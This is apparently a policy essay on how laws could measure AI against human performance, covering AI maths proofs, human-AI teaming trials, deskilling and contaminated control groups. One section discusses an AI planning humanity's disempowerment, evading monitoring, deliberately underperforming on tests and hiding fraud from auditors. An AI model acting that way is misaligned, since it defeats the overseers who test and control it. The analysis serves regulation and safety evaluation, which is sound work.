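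OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October 2026. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. The proof supposes that a better method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows. The release includes a Lean proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, whatever kind of numbers the matrices contain.

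Ignoring constant factors, the usual method takes 10¹² operations for a grid with 10,000 rows, the best method of 2024 takes about 3 × 10⁹, and the new one takes 10⁹. The saving is theoretical, and Maier doesn't expect it to change practical computing. But AI improved on the best human method and showed that no method can have a lower exponent than the new one.

Maier lists several researchers who re-proved or extended the October method within weeks, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote it out for other specialists. Mathematicians could follow and build on the idea once they had it, which suggests that the AI's advantage here lay in finding it.

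Both results are in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. They make it hard to deny that AI, at least with expert guidance, can exceed humanity's collective record in the field. A single success would prove little, but Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Similar evidence would be hard to find in law, diplomacy or medicine, because few other fields have a list of open problems or an agreed way to tell when someone has solved one.

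### How much credit goes to the AI?

Alpöge did a good deal of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied technical steps that amazed him, including a suggested length for one chain of constructions, and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November.

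On this account the winner was a mathematician with an AI, drawing on a rival company's result and a large library of human mathematics. As with Axiom's project, the result doesn't show what the AI could have done with less help. Giving the same model to people of varying skill would be one way to find out. If a good graduate student could have steered it to the proof, most of the credit for the last stage belongs to Claude. If only Alpöge and a few others could, the proof is better evidence of what those people can do with AI than of what Claude can do itself.

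The same dispute arose in September over the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents reached a solution in 88 hours, but points to earlier human research and asks "what actually counts as an AI discovery?" Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof.

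Almost any achievement, whether by a person or an AI system, looks less impressive after subtracting what its author learned from others. Wiles also relied on other mathematicians' theorems. A drafter could reasonably ignore inherited knowledge, which people and AI systems both have, and consider only help received during the task. Even that help may matter less for a safety law than for a prize, because a system that is dangerous only with an expert's guidance is still dangerous if an expert is willing to guide it.

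The comparison is harder still because checkers can accept a proof that people don't yet understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its main argument still rests on 13 statements that the guide doesn't prove outright. If mathematical performance includes explaining a result to other people, the first version of the proof was incomplete, but if it means only establishing what is true, the proof was finished when the checkers accepted it.

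### Disempowerment as a contest

The second test in Sanders and Casar's summary is whether an AI could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Humanity is the AI's opponent in this test, so the result depends on how people respond, unlike a comparison of scores, where the AI and humans can be tested separately.

As with the British test, a narrow AI might win, such as one that excelled only at designing pathogens. Conversely, an AI that beat every expert at every task might be unable to disempower anyone if it ran on one isolated computer with a guard beside the power switch. Williams recalls that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book, imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped prove the hypothesis without acquiring any such power.

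The outcome also depends on resources. Ten million copies of a model with access to bank accounts and laboratories are a much stronger opponent than ten copies without either. If "system" means the model alone, the test leaves out much of what determines the outcome. If "system" also includes the model's resources, a company could make a lawful system illegal by renting more computers.

Humanity might not fight as a team. Some people might not notice the attack, and others might help the AI for money or out of conviction. A court would have to decide whether to assume a united defence or the disorganised one that people would probably mount. This matters because an AI could be able to defeat a disorganised defence but not a united one.

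The word "plan" leaves another gap, because AI could disempower people without planning to. *Keep the Future Human* warns that AI could "disempower the vast majority of humanity" by absorbing social and economic activity into systems run by a few giant companies. This could happen as people handed over one decision after another because the AI was quicker or cheaper. The owners of those companies might keep their power, so it is doubtful whether "humanity" would have lost power in the sense the summary requires.

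### Would anyone know in time?

The main objection to a civilisation-level threshold is that the only conclusive evidence of crossing it would be humanity's defeat. The same objection applies to a ban defined by extinction. Even a regulator who tried to act earlier might get little warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, noted that a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz adds that many of them had not updated their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026.

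Supporters can reply that the summary's test refers to "sufficient capabilities" and doesn't require an attempt. Engineers work out how much load would collapse a bridge by testing its steel and joints, without destroying the bridge. Regulators could similarly test whether an AI can evade monitoring, break into secure networks, obtain money and computing power, manipulate officials, or help to make weapons.

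Testing the components of a plan for disempowerment gives earlier warning than waiting for a credible complete plan, because the overall danger can grow suddenly while the components improve gradually. Suppose disempowerment requires six steps, each with an independent probability p of success. The whole plan then succeeds with probability p⁶, which is only 1.6% if p is 50% but 53% if p is 90%. Even 1.6% is not safe if the AI can keep trying. Fifty independent attempts would give it a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, although people would presumably respond after the first few failures.

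Engineers know how a bridge's parts work together, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI would defeat humanity. The real steps would not be independent, there may be routes testers haven't thought of, and an AI might perform badly on purpose. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Scher and colleagues set their treaty's limit on training below the scale of some existing models. They want to stop development before an AI can automate AI research, a much lower threshold than the ability to overpower humanity.

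Regulators would also have to choose components that are relevant to the danger. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Williams thinks he may be right, but also that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even if it doesn't, the proof would be a warning about AI research, which relies heavily on mathematics and coding, but much weaker evidence that an AI could manipulate a government.

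## May the humans in the comparison use AI?

Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so a court could count it as either human or AI performance. If "human performance" means what people do without AI, the proof is evidence that AI has exceeded it. If it includes what people do with AI, the proof raises the baseline that Claude has to beat.

A law could allow the humans no tools, ordinary tools such as search engines and calculators, any AI except the system under test, or every tool including that system. The table applies each rule to an invented test of tax advice, on which the AI working alone scores 80 out of 100.

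| What the advisers may use | Advisers' score | Does the AI exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Yes |
| Ordinary tools | 60 | Yes |
| Other AI systems | 74 | Yes |
| The system under test | 85 | No |

The same AI therefore exceeds human performance under three rules and falls short of it under the fourth. Few people would defend the first rule, but a rule that allows ordinary tools has to distinguish those tools from AI, which is hard now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

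### Comparing an AI with its own users

Letting the humans use the system under test creates a logical problem: however good the system becomes, it can outscore them only if their involvement lowers the result. Advisers who have the system can always submit its answers unchanged and score 80, as it would alone. Their score differs from 80 only if they improve or spoil some of its answers.

Let A be the share of questions the AI gets right alone, r the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The pair's score is

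P = A + r(1 − A) − dA

An adviser who corrects 40% of an AI's mistakes and spoils 3.75% of its right answers raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. If those rates stay the same as the AI improves, the adviser adds nothing once the AI reaches about 91%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. When the AI scores 95% alone, it outperforms the people who use it, since the pair scores only 93.4%.

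The rule then tests whether people still add anything. An AI could become illegal because its users were overconfident in their own judgment. If they learned to accept every answer it gave, the AI alone and the pair would score the same. The AI would no longer exceed the pair, but it would "match" it, which is enough under the Hawley–Blumenthal wording. Under a law that says "exceed", a developer would want testers who deferred to the AI, while a safety regulator should want the people who supervise AI to question it.

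### Do people still add anything?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

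The same researchers now run a version that updates itself, with AI agents finding and reading the papers. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI help again improved people's performance, by 0.53, but people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, though the researchers warn that this division of work may not be the cause.

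Two recent trials with doctors included all three conditions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. The AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on both. The table also includes two experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis that had similar participants and similar AI accuracy but different tasks.

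| Task | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Kidney diagnosis | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| General diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |

The bird task is the only one where people working with the AI beat the AI alone, and also the only one where unaided people did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. If this pattern held for every task, an AI would overtake assisted people at about the same point as unaided people, and the choice of baseline would make little practical difference. But results varied widely between experiments, so a court couldn't assume that the average applied to tax advice or hacking.

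Doctors in the kidney trial lost the AI's advantage by not adopting its correct answers. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 suggested a correct one, but the doctor ended up with a correct answer in only 85 of them. Bad advice did almost no harm, since only one correct answer became wrong after a mistaken suggestion.

How people work with the AI could also decide a case. Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to an earlier one by Ethan Goh and colleagues, and used the same format and scoring. In Goh's trial, doctors with GPT-4 did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. In Everett's, the AI's lead over doctors using it was too small to rule out chance. Both trials used versions of GPT-4, but under a law that compared AI with its own users, Goh's result would have favoured the prosecution and Everett's the defence.

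Help from AI can even lower the baseline. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Chatbots given the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, free to use whatever they would normally use at home, did better than the people with chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

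The chatbots were already old when the study appeared, and later models may be better at prompting for missing information. Even so, people who rely on an AI don't always score as well as the AI does alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports scores, where lower is better, of 5.5 for AI alone, 14.7 for people alone, and 10.4 for people who largely delegated the work to AI. People who used AI to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, much worse than people without AI, but there were only nine of them.

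People are most likely to keep improving on an AI's results where they know things the AI doesn't. *Networked Intelligence* (2026) argues that an expert adds no accuracy when the AI can see everything relevant and already finds the best answer, but can help when the expert has local evidence the AI lacks. For example, a doctor in the room can notice that a patient is limping. A written test that gives both sides the same facts removes this advantage, so it will tend to underestimate how much people add at work.

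### Teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let anyone enter with any mixture of people and programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that human-machine teams consistently came first, although programs were already stronger than any human.

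The advantage of human-computer teams in freestyle chess tournaments may have been modest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared their play with that of programs playing alone in the same years. The teams chose the same move as a later, stronger program more often than the programs did, but their errors were slightly larger on average.

The advantage did not last. By 2017, a program had won a major freestyle tournament, with the best human-machine team third. Shoresh and Loewenstein later built artificial teams from a program that imitates human players and another that taught itself chess. When the two picked different moves, a third program chose between them. With evenly matched partners, the team with the best choosing program scored 54% against an opponent, compared with 40% for the better partner alone. The gain disappeared once the self-taught partner was much stronger.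 A choosing program that could look ahead at how both partners and the opponent would play still produced large gains, so the weaker partner did suggest useful moves. But no choosing program that played under normal conditions could reliably pick them out.

The international rules of correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move, allow the use of chess programs. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he used to win by researching positions that the programs could not yet evaluate correctly. Programs based on neural networks have removed most of those opportunities, and one of his wins in the final came from an opponent's clerical error. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games in the next final were draws. The other ten were wins only because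 a player had died, and ten people shared the title.

Those draws suggest that human skill now makes almost no difference between players with good programs. They also show a weakness in using assisted people as the baseline. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, no future program can beat a person whose program is already good enough to draw. An AI could therefore be far better than every unaided player and never exceed the assisted ones. The same would happen in any test where people's tools already let them reach the top score.

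### What safety testers let the control group use

Researchers face the same choice about tools in uplift studies, which measure how much an AI helps people do a task, often a dangerous one. They compare people who have the AI with a control group that doesn't. Studies of biological weapons usually measure how much AI adds to what anyone can already find online, so the control group normally gets the internet.

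*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how well novices solved biology problems with and without AI models from several companies. The novices without AI could search the web but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Experts provided a second baseline on four of the eight sets of problems, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat the experts on three of the four sets. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

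AI help made much less difference in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers blocked AI models for the control group on the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post, so that nobody could ask an expert for help. Both groups could use YouTube and rated it the most useful resource. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did get further through most of the individual steps.

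A statute with an unaided baseline could copy these rules almost word for word. The rules would still need enforcing, since four of the 76 people in Hong's control group admitted to occasionally using AI.

An uplift study differs from a superintelligence test, though, because it compares people who have AI with people who don't, and needs no score for the AI alone. Both biology studies also gave participants models from several companies, so they measured the effect of AI in general. A regulator who wanted to know what one new model added would need a control group that already had the existing models.

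### The case for unaided humans

An unaided baseline is closer to the ordinary meaning of the American bills. If a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote, few teachers would call it the student's cognitive performance. People object less to calculators and reference books, so the ordinary meaning probably allows those but not tools that replace most of a person's thinking. Which tools are acceptable also depends on the setting, since consulting a chess program is legal in correspondence chess but cheating in almost every other kind.

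A stronger argument for excluding AI is that it keeps the baseline more stable. Each new AI model raises what people can do with AI, but doesn't directly raise what they can do without it (and may lower it, if they lose skills they no longer practise). A developer could therefore compare a system with last year's scores for people working without AI and expect those scores still to be roughly right.

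A drafter can set a high bar without allowing the humans to use AI by choosing more capable people, such as the best expert or a team of fifty. This answers the objection that an unaided baseline is too easy to beat because AI already outperforms most people at so many tasks. Giving a median adult a powerful AI also sets a high bar, but mostly because of the AI's abilities.

### The case for assisted humans

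Some researchers think testing people against AI is the wrong way to evaluate it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for evaluating AI together with the people who use it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* makes a similar case for medicine, partly because regulators already require human oversight there. It proposes testing whether doctors do better with AI than without it. A hospital should want to know that before buying a system, but the result can't show whether the system is a superintelligence, since accountants also do better with a pocket calculator than without one.

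The better argument for letting the humans use AI is that the people who would have to oversee a dangerous system, or defend a country against one, will have AI of their own. Suppose a system can hide fraud from any unaided auditor, but auditors with AI catch it every time. Under an unaided baseline, the system would count as beyond human ability, even though people using AI could still control it.

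This supports counting the help that overseers would get in practice, which may be less than their tools could offer. The kidney specialists had the right answer on the screen in 178 cases and failed to use it in more than half of them. An overseer could make the same mistake with an AI's warning about fraud. A regulator would have to test people with the training and time they would have on the job, and repeat the test whenever the tools changed.

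The control argument also gives a reason to exclude the system under test from the AI that the humans may use. A government trying to shut down an AI that was resisting could not count on that AI's help.

### Leaving out the system and its close relatives

A compromise would let people use any AI except the system under test and its close relatives. In the tax example, the baseline becomes 74, and the AI exceeds it with 80. This removes the logical problem, because the advisers can no longer copy answers from the system they are competing against.

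The definition has to exclude models related to the system being tested too, or a developer could give the humans a renamed copy. Related models would also be poor overseers, since a slightly altered copy would probably share many of the original's errors. *Networked Intelligence* points out that a single model's errors are correlated, and describes an independent expert as valuable because it fails in different ways.

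A copy of the system with small changes is clearly a relative, but it is harder to classify the same company's previous model, a smaller model trained on the system's answers, or a rival's product built from much of the same data. A statute could exclude every model from the same developer, and any model that started from the system's parameters or learned from its outputs. That would catch most deliberate evasion, but a regulator would need access to training records to enforce it.

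A more serious defect is that the legality of one company's AI would depend on its competitors' products. Suppose two companies independently build systems that each score 80, and advisers using either one score 85. Both systems are legal because neither outscores advisers who have the other. If one company withdrew its product and advisers using the next-best AI scored only 74, the other company's system would exceed the baseline without having changed.

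Competition could also let the whole industry pass any fixed level. Suppose a law prohibits an AI from beating assisted people by 10 points or more, and advisers with ordinary tools score 60. Company A releases a system that scores 69, and advisers who use it reach 72. Company B then releases one that scores 81, and advisers who use that reach 84. Company A then releases a system that scores 93. Each system was only 9 points ahead of assisted advisers when it was released, so every release was legal, but the last system is 33 points ahead of advisers with ordinary tools. Excluding relatives doesn't prevent this, because each company's rival supplies the next baseline. The law would have to freeze the list of permitted AI tools at a set date.

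## How is AI use changing what people can do?

AI use could raise the assisted human baseline and lower the unaided one. People with AI do better as the tools improve, while people without it may do worse if they have stopped practising. Freezing the list of permitted tools would keep new AI from raising the scores of the people in the comparison, but it would not prevent changes in their own skills.

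Students may already be getting better at mathematics with AI and worse without it. FutureEd describes a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, who compared students' answers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of word problems that students got right fell to about 60% in supervised exams but rose in unsupervised work. Exam scores did not fall on graphing problems, which are presumably harder to hand to a chatbot, so a general decline in mathematical ability is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the researchers could not prove that the students had used AI.

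### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

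This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates had been due to luck.

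The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the centres' rate without it a few months earlier. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so the patients or the workload had probably changed too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in the trials' control groups had also lost skill, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

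A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, but they kept no clear benefit afterwards. The trial makes a loss as large as the one found in Poland unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller loss is still possible.

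The evidence that using AI makes experts lose established skills within months is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. A journal commentary on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its results reassuring.

### People who learn with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand high school students. An ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and a tutoring version with safeguards raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than students who had never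 had AI help. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

Even fifteen minutes of using AI can affect how well people then work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants attempted 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone attempted three more. The AI group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the control group. An earlier version of the experiment found a much bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded people who did badly in the practice round, and weaker participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

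How people used the AI seems to matter. Participants who mostly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

Software developers show a similar loss when they learn something new. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved by 1.95 points without AI and by 1.32 points when AI help was cheap, though the difference could be due to chance.

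But one supervised experiment had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), people who had AI while they studied scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it, and some of the gain lasted a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews these trials, notes that the gains went mainly to people who asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

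The most convenient way of using AI probably lowers the unaided human baseline, though other ways need not. People may not notice the decline. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had played a board game with AI help did not reliably do better than others once they played alone, yet they rated their own success higher. A regulator therefore can't rely on self-reports alone to measure what people can do without AI.

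Even a large effect on learners would take years to show up in a whole profession. Suppose everyone who joins from now on performs 17% worse without AI than the people they replace, and one worker in 40 retires each year. After ten years, a quarter of the profession would be new, and its average performance without AI would be about 4% lower. The average would fall faster if experienced workers lost skill as well.

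### Developers who don't want to work without AI

The effect of AI on assisted people can change much faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the nonprofit METR. In it, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or barred from using AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

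METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. If this estimate and the first trial's were both right, a task that took a returning developer 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with the tools of early 2025 and 82 with those of late 2025. For new recruits, the estimated saving was 4%. METR thinks AI probably became more helpful, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

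The data are weak mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

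This kind of selection can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, plus two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

An unaided baseline would have the same problem. The people still willing to work without AI are probably better at it than their colleagues, and they would leave out the tasks they find hardest without it. A regulator who tested them would overestimate how well the profession does unaided, so an AI would have to be more capable to exceed the baseline. Higher pay would bring back some of the missing people, since METR's developers were mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to work without AI.

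The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that timing unaided software engineers is "mostly impossible now". It compares engineers who have never relied on AI to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists salvage from sunken ships because newer steel is slightly radioactive. In the post's made-up example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 takes an unaided engineer 20 hours today, but no trial has measured a loss nearly that large.

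Some "human" baselines already include help from AI. According to *weirdml time horizons*, METR let the people who set the baselines for RE-Bench, its collection of AI research tasks, use language models. A legislature that adopted published human scores would need to check the rules under which testers collected them.

### Control groups that secretly use AI

A control group is contaminated when people recruited to work without AI use it without telling the researchers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes participants who use a language model to translate the instructions and, at the other extreme, participants who let an AI agent complete the whole study.

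Some online workers were apparently using AI for paid tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that the workers used AI for 33–46% of the summaries, based on their keystrokes and a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing. The study covered only 46 summaries, and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot.

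In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a more typical survey in July and August 2025 and flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% on Prolific, a site that caters to academic researchers. Everyone on Prolific denied using AI. They flagged nobody in another Prolific group of 50 who were asked not to use AI, but a drop from four people to none could be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but many participants then gave useless answers.

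Copying and pasting is also becoming a less reliable sign of AI use. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to AI agents that can operate a web browser, and Claude's agent entered answers without triggering the paste detector. It refused every time the survey asked people to answer without AI, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 such surveys.

Researchers often can't tell how much online workers use AI to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had not asked them to avoid it.

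The damage depends on which human baseline the law uses. If a share c of the control group copies the AI's answers, the group's average score becomes

observed baseline = (1 − c)H + cA

where H is the true unaided average and A is the AI's score. With H at 60 and A at 80, contamination of 8% raises the baseline to 61.6, which hardly matters. At 83.7% it rises to 76.7, and most of the AI's 20-point lead disappears. A median-human baseline would do even worse in that case, because more than half the "humans" would have the AI's score, and so would the median.

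A best-expert baseline is far more fragile, because one expert who cheats by using AI can set the top score. In the virus-laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 5% of the control group admitted to using AI. If each of 24 experts independently had a 5% chance of using AI, there would be a 71% chance that at least one did.

Contamination may not always raise the baseline. Of the people Xu and Malkin flagged, 67% answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because careless people are more likely to use AI. Supervision reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, people who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules on the supervised test that followed, although the learning gain remained when the researchers excluded the rule-breakers.

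### Which occupations will lose an unaided baseline first?

Software development is the clearest case. Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least monthly, and two other surveys with figures of 90% and 93%. In the first half of 2025, METR could still run a trial that included work done without AI, but by February 2026 it considered that design unreliable. An unaided baseline can therefore become hard to observe within about a year, long before most people in the occupation have lost the ability to work without AI.

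Human results without AI are hardest to collect on long tasks. Testers can easily watch a programmer for an hour to make sure they don't use AI. *cyborg evals* notes that competitive programmers still practise without AI, but their contests don't resemble professional jobs that last 8 to 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for research and development are also getting harder to measure. As AI takes on longer jobs, testers need human results on longer tasks. For a 200-hour task, they would have to keep each participant away from AI for five working weeks.

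Translators, copywriters and data analysts are likely to follow software developers in adopting AI, because they also work on computers, often alone, and can easily open a chatbot. The data on their adoption is weaker than the data on developers, so the timing is a guess.

The unaided human baseline should remain measurable for longer where someone other than the worker controls the AI. A hospital can switch off a polyp detector for a day and count what its doctors find, as the Polish centres did. Lawyers and accountants sit supervised exams before they qualify, and these will continue to show what new entrants can do without AI in a few hours. The exams won't show how well an accountant with twenty years' experience could audit a large company without AI, and few firms would allow the months-long test needed to measure that.

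## Should the baseline be fixed at a date or move with the population?

AI is probably making people better at many tasks when they use it, and making some people worse when they work without it. A law's threshold could therefore be quite different in 2040 than in 2026 unless the law specifies which year's humans count. A fixed-date baseline is human performance on a date named in the law, with the tools available then. A moving baseline is human performance when someone applies the law. For example, a regulator in 2040 would compare an AI with the accountants of 2026 if the law fixed the baseline at that year, and with the accountants of 2040 if the baseline moved.

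Suppose a law bans any AI that scores at least twice the human baseline on a test with no maximum score. The best AI scores 100 today, people using AI tools score 80, and both scores double every year. If the law fixes the baseline at 100, perhaps because a team of experts scored 100 on the day the law passed, the AI reaches the limit of 200 after one year. If the baseline is whatever people using AI tools score at the time, the AI always scores 1.25 times the baseline and never reaches the limit.

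| Years after the law passes | AI's score | Assisted people's score | AI relative to a fixed 100 | AI relative to the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 2 (banned) | 1.25 |
| 3 | 800 | 640 | 8 (banned) | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,560 | 32 (banned) | 1.25 |

The expert team started with a higher score than the assisted people, so the date explains only part of this difference. But if the law had fixed the baseline at the assisted people's score of 80, the AI would have reached the limit even sooner, after about eight months.

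The moving baseline works better if people improve more slowly than AI. Let A and H be the starting scores of the AI and the people, a and h the years each takes to double, and k the multiple at which the ban applies. The AI reaches the limit after

t = log₂(kH / A) / (1/a − 1/h)

years. If people's scores double every 15 months instead of every 12, t is 3.4 years, and the AI scores about 1,050 by then. If people improve as fast as the AI, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the ban never applies, however capable the AI becomes.

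A margin in points works differently from a multiple. The AI's lead in the table starts at 20 points and doubles every year, so a ban on AIs that lead by 100 points would cover it after 2.3 years, even with a moving baseline.

### Fixed dates in forecasts and company policies

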